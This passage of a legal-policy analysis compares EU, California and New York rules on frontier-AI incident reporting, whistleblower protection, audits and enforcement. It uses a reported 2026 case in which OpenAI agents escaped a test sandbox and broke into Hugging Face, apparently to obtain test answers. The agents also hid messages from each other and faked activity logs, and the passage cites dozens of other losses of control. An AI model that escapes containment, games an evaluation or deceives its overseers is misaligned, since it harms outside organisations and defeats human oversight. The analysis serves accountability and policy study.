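- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour

The Code takes its definition of "serious incident" from Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Code sets reporting deadlines for these events and another for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

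The definitions lead to quite different results. In the table, no event causes more than $1 billion in damage.

| Event | The Code | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model permanently disables a power station; nobody is hurt | 2 days | No report | No report |
| A thief copies a model's weights; nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Someone dies after following medical advice from a model that is working normally | 10 days | Probably no report | Probably no report |
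| A model escapes its developer's control and seriously injures one person | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer and switches off its own monitoring; no harm follows | No deadline | 15 days, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

The state laws are broader in the last row, the only one where a company must report a warning sign before any harm occurs. Under the Code, such an event would probably be a "near miss", which a company must take into account and which may require it to update its Model Report. The AI Office could therefore still learn of the event, but more slowly.

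Strangely, the state laws require a company to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but don't require it to tell the state that someone has stolen them until the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, the original bill would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident that merely demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

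### When the clock starts

The deadlines also start at different moments. California gives a company 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the text in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this as a significant win for the legislature, because Governor Hochul's proposal had followed California on both the 15 days and the trigger. Under the Code, a company must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

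Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in March 2027 and breaks into a hospital network, and a patient is injured as a result. By noon on 1 March the developer has logs that point to its own model, and on 10 March it confirms that its model was responsible. New York's reporting deadline is noon on 4 March. The Code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach is probably 6 March. California's is 16 March if the logs count as discovery, or 25 March if only confirmation does.

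If the model is still endangering patients' lives, both states set a shorter deadline. A company that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The authority need not be the office that receives ordinary reports, and DWT gives law enforcement and public safety agencies as examples.

A report in either state can be very short. The form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The company can add information later but doesn't have to.

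Under the Code, a company's first report must identify the model, the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and describe the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, analyzing the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

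### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Most of California's definition clearly doesn't apply. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the public accounts don't describe a theft of OpenAI's weights. The loss-of-control category would otherwise fit well, since OpenAI had confined the models and they got out, but it requires that the incident be one "causing death or bodily injury". Without that requirement, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to California.

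That leaves deception, where Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions one by one in July:

- Deceptive techniques against the developer: they thought this arguable, because it wasn't yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case became stronger in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the evaluators at METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.
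- Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour: the models were in an evaluation, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. This reads too much into the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skills.
- Materially increased catastrophic risk: Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because the harm was small and a long way from mass casualties. The best reply is that unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control both appear in the definition of catastrophic risk, and these models did both. But the law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, or how anyone should measure it.

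Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke before METR published its findings, and his view doesn't bind a court. The office later said that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have raised the same doubts. Its trigger might have helped a little, since a company with good reason to believe that its agents had deceived it would have had to report without waiting for proof. The original RAISE Act would have fit the incident better because it didn't require an injury or deception, though the state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the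 incident too, but he wrote that bill and was running for Congress on his record.

Under the Code, the incident fits the five-day category for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, so its first report would have been due by 26 July. The Act's definition, which prevails over the Code's wording, doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI could argue that the break-in caused no serious harm to property. It could also point out that one of the models was unreleased and that the legal duty behind the Code is weak before release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the Code's commitment to report covers a model's entire lifecycle. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

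### Should the state definition be wider?

Arnold and Llerena object that the deception category requires a company to know, before it reports, whether a model deceived its developer and whether this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An investigation would have to settle both questions. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures.

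The obvious drawback is the volume of reports. Models misbehave in tests all the time, so an office that received every case could miss the important ones, and engineers could end up writing reports instead of fixing problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest slower, periodic reports for less urgent events, and a brief initial notice when a full report would interfere with the response. Volume is also less of a concern if a report needs only a date and a few sentences.

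The legislature's reasons favour a wider definition. It found in SB 53 that incident reports let the government respond if dangerous capabilities "emerge" in frontier models. Under a rule triggered mostly by deaths and injuries, the state learns of such capabilities after they have done damage, when it would probably have heard about them anyway. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence for future policy and lists better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs to secure.

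OpenAI also wants California's law changed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It would require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident closely fits this description. But the passage Engadget quotes is about monitoring, which would help a company notice such an incident without obliging it to tell the state.

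For now the public depends on companies to volunteer the details, and the companies can limit what outsiders investigate. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate the attack, but only for an 18-day period, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. By September, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Other developers may have had no incidents, or may have seen no reason to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

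### Who gets to read the reports

Even if OpenAI had owed California a report, the public could not have requested a copy, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

California's Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymised, aggregated information every year, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. There are so few large developers that describing an incident in any detail would often identify the company, so the office will have to be vague or risk breaking anonymity.

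California and New York must each set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, so a company in Hugging Face's position could inform the state directly. California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

The federal government could also receive the information instead of the state, because California can accept a federal rule as equivalent even if it doesn't require companies to report to the state. New York has a similar arrangement, but Cooley notes that a company using it must send the state a copy of each federal report.

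### Whistleblowers

When a company decides that an incident isn't reportable, an employee may be the only person able to challenge that decision. The Seoul commitments don't mention employees who raise concerns. In Paragraph VI, companies promise internal accountability, but they don't promise not to retaliate against critics.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers through a separate chapter of California's Labor Code. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting certain concerns, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection covers reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe the report is true. If an OpenAI safety researcher had told the attorney general in August that the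 company should have reported the Hugging Face incident, the researcher would probably have been protected even if the state was right that the company didn't have to report it.

The chapter also makes such cases easier to win. An employee only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to, say, a dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order a company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

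Large frontier developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who does so gets monthly updates on the investigation, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any in which they are accused.

The main weakness is that the definition of a covered employee includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most engineers, or a salesperson who learned that the company had hidden a test result, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The chapter protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Its definition of a critical safety incident is slightly wider than the one for company reports, since it includes theft of model weights that damages property. An employee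 whose job is to handle such thefts can therefore be covered even when the company doesn't have to report them.

New York's original RAISE Act covered more people. According to Cooley, one section protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The amendment removed that section. New York's general whistleblower law still applies, but contractors who test models no longer have specific protection, and companies have no duty to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

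The Code treats whistleblower protection as part of the "healthy risk culture" that Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote. Its indicators of such a culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. The protection against retaliation covers anyone who learned the information through work for the company, including contractors. But a company could argue that it had a healthy culture without meeting every indicator.

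Binding protection for whistleblowers in the EU comes from the 2019 whistleblower directive and Article 87 of the AI Act rather than from the Code, which preserves those obligations in a recital. Each member state implements the directive in its own law, so an employee in Paris and one in Dublin who report the same company to the AI Office may have different remedies if the company dismisses them.

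## Supervision, audits and penalties

Under paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, each company promises to keep its other commitments by setting up internal governance, assigning roles and providing enough resources. The paragraph gives nobody outside the company a role, so the company would have to detect its own breaches and discipline itself.

The Code and the state laws also ask companies to organise themselves, but they give regulators the power to demand answers or seek fines. Regulators in the EU and California took their first formal steps in 2026. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, basing the case on laws much older than SB 53.

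### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code turns Seoul's "roles" into four jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the commitment, lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure 8.1 a company must give each job to someone, and its framework must describe who has which:

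- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. It would normally go to a committee of the board.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It would normally go to the executives who run research or products.
- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on them, for example as chief risk officer.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole arrangement works. An internal audit team could do this, with outside help "as appropriate".

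The Code presumes that a company meets the measure if it divides the four jobs in this way, and the executive who does the monitoring must not also run research or product development. The Seoul text would allow one person to do all four. Suppose a head of research wants to release a model in June and two of the planned tests are running late. Under the Code, she owns the risk, but a colleague with no stake in the launch has to check whether the tests happened, and the board committee hears from both.

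Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is an unusual requirement in a governance rule, but safety testers and training teams often compete for the same chips.

The Commission published the study in October 2026. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification is greatest, compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. The checklist gives the AI Office convenient questions to ask any company that appears to have too few risk-management roles, though it doesn't change the Code.

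SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require a large frontier developer to describe, as one of ten framework topics, the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework. Neither law requires a company to separate the people who build models from the people who check them.

### What each regulator can do

| | EU | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
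| Who can penalise a company | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for some filing failures |
| Power to demand more information | Formal requests, with fines for bad answers | None in the statute; the attorney general has general subpoena powers | DIGIT can add reporting duties by regulation |
| Power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Power to restrict a model | Yes, in serious cases | No | Only through the bar on operating without a disclosure statement |
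| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for some filing failures |

Mondaq describes the AI Office's powers as a series of steps. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can require a company to provide documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company can also incur a fine during this process by ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

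The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The state penalties grow with the number of violations. If a company released five models without running the tests its framework promised, and a court counted each release separately, California could seek up to $5 million and New York up to $13 million. The New York legislature's original RAISE Act set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, which would have allowed up to $130 million for the same five releases.

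Both states' large penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but neither law sets such a penalty for failing to do so. New York's act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, according to the guide in the National Law Review. The act does preserve other legal duties and remedies.

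### Rules against false statements

California's and New York's laws each contain two bans on misleading the public. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and no large frontier developer may mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers the same two subjects.

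These bans also cover what a company says outside its framework, subject in California to the good-faith defence.

The limit to catastrophic risk is just as important. Suppose a company says its test environments are secure, although its own logs show that agents have escaped from them a dozen times. The attorney general would have to connect that statement to a catastrophic risk, and the company would reply that the agents had only reached a few websites. The company would have a much weaker defence if it said a model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons when its own experiment had found that it did.

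Under the EU's rule, the Commission can fine a company for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but the rule does not cover what the company tells the public. A company that told the Office about a dozen escapes and told its customers about none would not breach it.

### Who checks the checkers

Unlike an outside evaluator, who tests a model, an auditor checks whether the company did what the law or its own framework requires. American legislators have repeatedly proposed audits and then removed them.

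SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 and New York's bill lost similar requirements before they became law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's law ended up weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

Illinois's S.B. 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's but brings back independent safety compliance audits, according to The Paypers. A large developer that operates in all three states will therefore have to prepare for an audit, whatever California and New York require.

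Such an audit is more useful the more a company's conduct differs from what it publishes. Suppose a company commits in its framework to run 20 tests before every release, but runs only 17 and reports that it "completed its pre-release assessment and found the risks acceptable". A regulator who reads only this summary has no reason to ask about the other three. An auditor with the test logs and a copy of the framework would find the omission in an afternoon. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would give an auditor some of the necessary material, but it does not require anyone outside the company to review them routinely.

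There are good arguments against relying on audits. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and those who do often want to work for the developers. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. The Code bars evaluators from depending financially on the company, but that rule is hard to apply in a market with a handful of clients. A compliance audit also tests only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that promised three tests and ran three would pass, however dangerous its model.

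Still, the last objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that has to satisfy an auditor needs promises precise enough to check. Audits therefore discourage vague promises, though how strongly will depend on whether Illinois lets an auditor report that a promise is too vague to verify.

The Code's closest equivalent to an audit is its assurance role, which a company can keep entirely in-house where outside help isn't "appropriate". The AI Office is supposed to provide the outside check.

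### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers before the Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

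Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first, about training data summaries and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. The second covered safety and security, including outside evaluations, protection of models against theft and tampering, and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't identified the companies that received the safety questions, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers.

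Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, and only a few companies have such models. The figure of 30 companies is therefore a poor measure of how many developers have had to answer questions about their safety practices.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. The title might also suggest that a company can decline to answer. A company can ignore a simple request about AI systems under the Office's direct supervision, according to Mondaq, but the provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine for doing so.

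The Office has also opened channels for others to send it evidence. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Those companies can complain under Article 89 that the model's provider has broken the Act. They may notice problems early because they see how a model behaves in real products, but they depend on the provider and may not want to annoy it.

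By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Under the Code, companies have already agreed to tell the Office about such developments without being asked.

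Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote the open letter that Uuk summarised, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They ask the Commission to follow its requests with the other steps available to it, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their computing power and test results.

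The case for moving slowly is that a fine needs a supporting record, and the Office had held its powers for less than four months. The point about verification is harder to answer, because a company's reply to a request is still its own account. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer only works if the Office can find out that the answer was misleading.

### California sues OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued the company on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first that a state has filed specifically over the cyberattacks.

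The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of using a "flawed and exploitable" environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

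Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the 80 incidents were losses of control that the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

The first of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

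The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. California cities and counties have used it against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Here the state argues that the potential harm to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court would have to accept that a risk spread across the internet is similar enough to harms such as river pollution.

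In its suit against OpenAI, California seeks injunctions, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure testing environments.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He cited the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. His defence has some merit as a complaint about unfair treatment, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its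 own testing. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### SB 53's place in the case

The caption of the complaint cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the first section of the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The amount sought also suggests that the state is not suing under SB 53. According to IBTimes UK, the state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

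SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice that violates almost any other law is "unlawful," so the state could argue that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by violating SB 53. But the case does not depend on SB 53, and the state is not seeking that law's penalties.

This is striking because the state accuses OpenAI of two things that SB 53 was written to punish. In the complaint it alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A few features of SB 53 probably explain the choice:

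- Remedies. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. Under the older laws a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models.
- Harm. A misleading statement breaches SB 53 only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the company's framework. The Unfair Competition Law covers any statement that is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was false.
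- Documents. OpenAI's "internal policies" may not include the framework it designated under SB 53.
- Incidents. The official who spoke for the Office of Emergency Services had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The older law's own weakness is its small fines. If a court found one violation for each of 80 losses of control and fined both named defendants the maximum for each, the total would be $400,000. The state could reach a much larger figure by counting misleading statements instead, since California courts have sometimes treated each deceptive communication as a separate violation.

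If the nuisance claim succeeds, a judge will have decided how dangerous a company's testing can be before it becomes illegal, a question the legislature left out of SB 53. Nuisance doctrine has no thresholds, no definition of a frontier model and no role for the company's own framework.

SB 53 also failed to give the state the information it wanted. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports this as a charge of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If SB 53 had also required reports of losses of control without injury, the state would have had a list of them before it opened its investigation.

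Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it.

### Other cases

Four days before Bonta filed his suit, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes the former xAI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the same law as the state's first claim. The plaintiffs seek an injunction and argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand.

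They rely heavily on the companies' own words, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned of a roughly 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". They also list incidents other than the one involving Hugging Face, such as an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

The suit answers OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out, but the plaintiffs are private parties, so unlike the attorney general they must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it had to spend resources countering the practice, and these groups would probably have to persuade a judge that they did.

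Other states have pressed OpenAI without relying on a frontier AI law. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday argued that innovation cannot come at the expense of public safety. Pennsylvania and the other states in the coalition want OpenAI to be more open about the breach. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press.

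### New York prepares

The RAISE Act doesn't apply until 1 January 2027, so New York has had nothing to enforce yet. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until the law takes effect to register.

A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. EconoTimes reports that it will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and propose new policy. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her economic justice division, to lead the unit, and was still hiring staff.

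DIGIT collects registrations and reports, writes regulations and can penalise some filing failures itself. The attorney general's unit has to go to court for the larger penalties. DIGIT will therefore probably notice a late incident report first, but it needs the attorney general's unit to act on it. Large developers fund the oversight through yearly assessments, which makes DIGIT less dependent on the state budget.

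The daily penalty is small. According to the National Law Review's guide, a company that fails to file its disclosure statement, or puts false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That adds up to $365,000 over a full year. The act's bar on operating a frontier model without a current statement is a much bigger threat, but it's unclear how the state would use it. A spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how the state would enforce the act against unregistered companies.

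DIGIT's power to write regulations may matter most after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If the incident showed that companies were leaving something out of their reports, DIGIT could itself require them to report it, as long as the rule stayed within the act. California's officials would have to wait for the legislature.

### The federal effort to override state laws

Companies that dislike state AI rules could seek a federal law that overrides them all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

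President Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. He also ordered officials to draft a law for Congress and to use some federal broadband funding as leverage over the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

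An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges. It could argue that a state may not burden commerce across the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that affected farmers in other states (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*).

A better argument may be that the laws force companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defines and handles hate speech. SB 53 also makes companies publish their views, and a company could call its framework an opinion on a contested subject. California would answer that a framework describes a product's dangers and what its maker does about them, so it is more like a safety label than a political opinion.

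Neither Congress nor the task force had stopped the two state laws by late November 2026. SB 53 had been in force for almost eleven months, and New York was registering companies. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, which made an override along party lines less likely. They won partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised.

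A Congress that wants stronger rules might still replace the state laws with a federal one. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, Reuters reported. States could keep stricter rules only if the federal law set a minimum rather than a maximum. If it copied SB 53 and barred anything stricter, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its audits.

A federal law overriding state AI laws might not stop the suit against OpenAI, depending on its wording. California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to every business in the state, so Congress would have to write broadly to displace them for AI companies. A federal law that displaced SB 53 but left these laws in place would push states towards suits like the one Bonta has brought.

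### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories. According to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. He also promised to name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

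In form, the accord returns to the Seoul model, with companies making promises to a government that can't enforce them. It is more specific than paragraph VI, since the Seoul text mentions neither a board committee nor an auditor. The audits the companies promised the American president also go beyond what SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require. California legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 a year earlier.

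The main objection is that the accord could serve as a reason not to legislate. A president who opposes state AI laws can point to it as proof that the industry is policing itself, and the companies can drop out without penalty. The companies could answer that they can hire an auditor faster than Congress can pass a law requiring one. Outsiders can easily test that argument by asking each of the six companies who its auditor is.

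State law may also give the accord more force than its signatories intended. If a company said it was keeping its promises under the accord but had never appointed an auditor, a state could treat the claim as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. In the OpenAI case, California's attorney general is already using the company's public assurances against it, and he doesn't need to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to make them.
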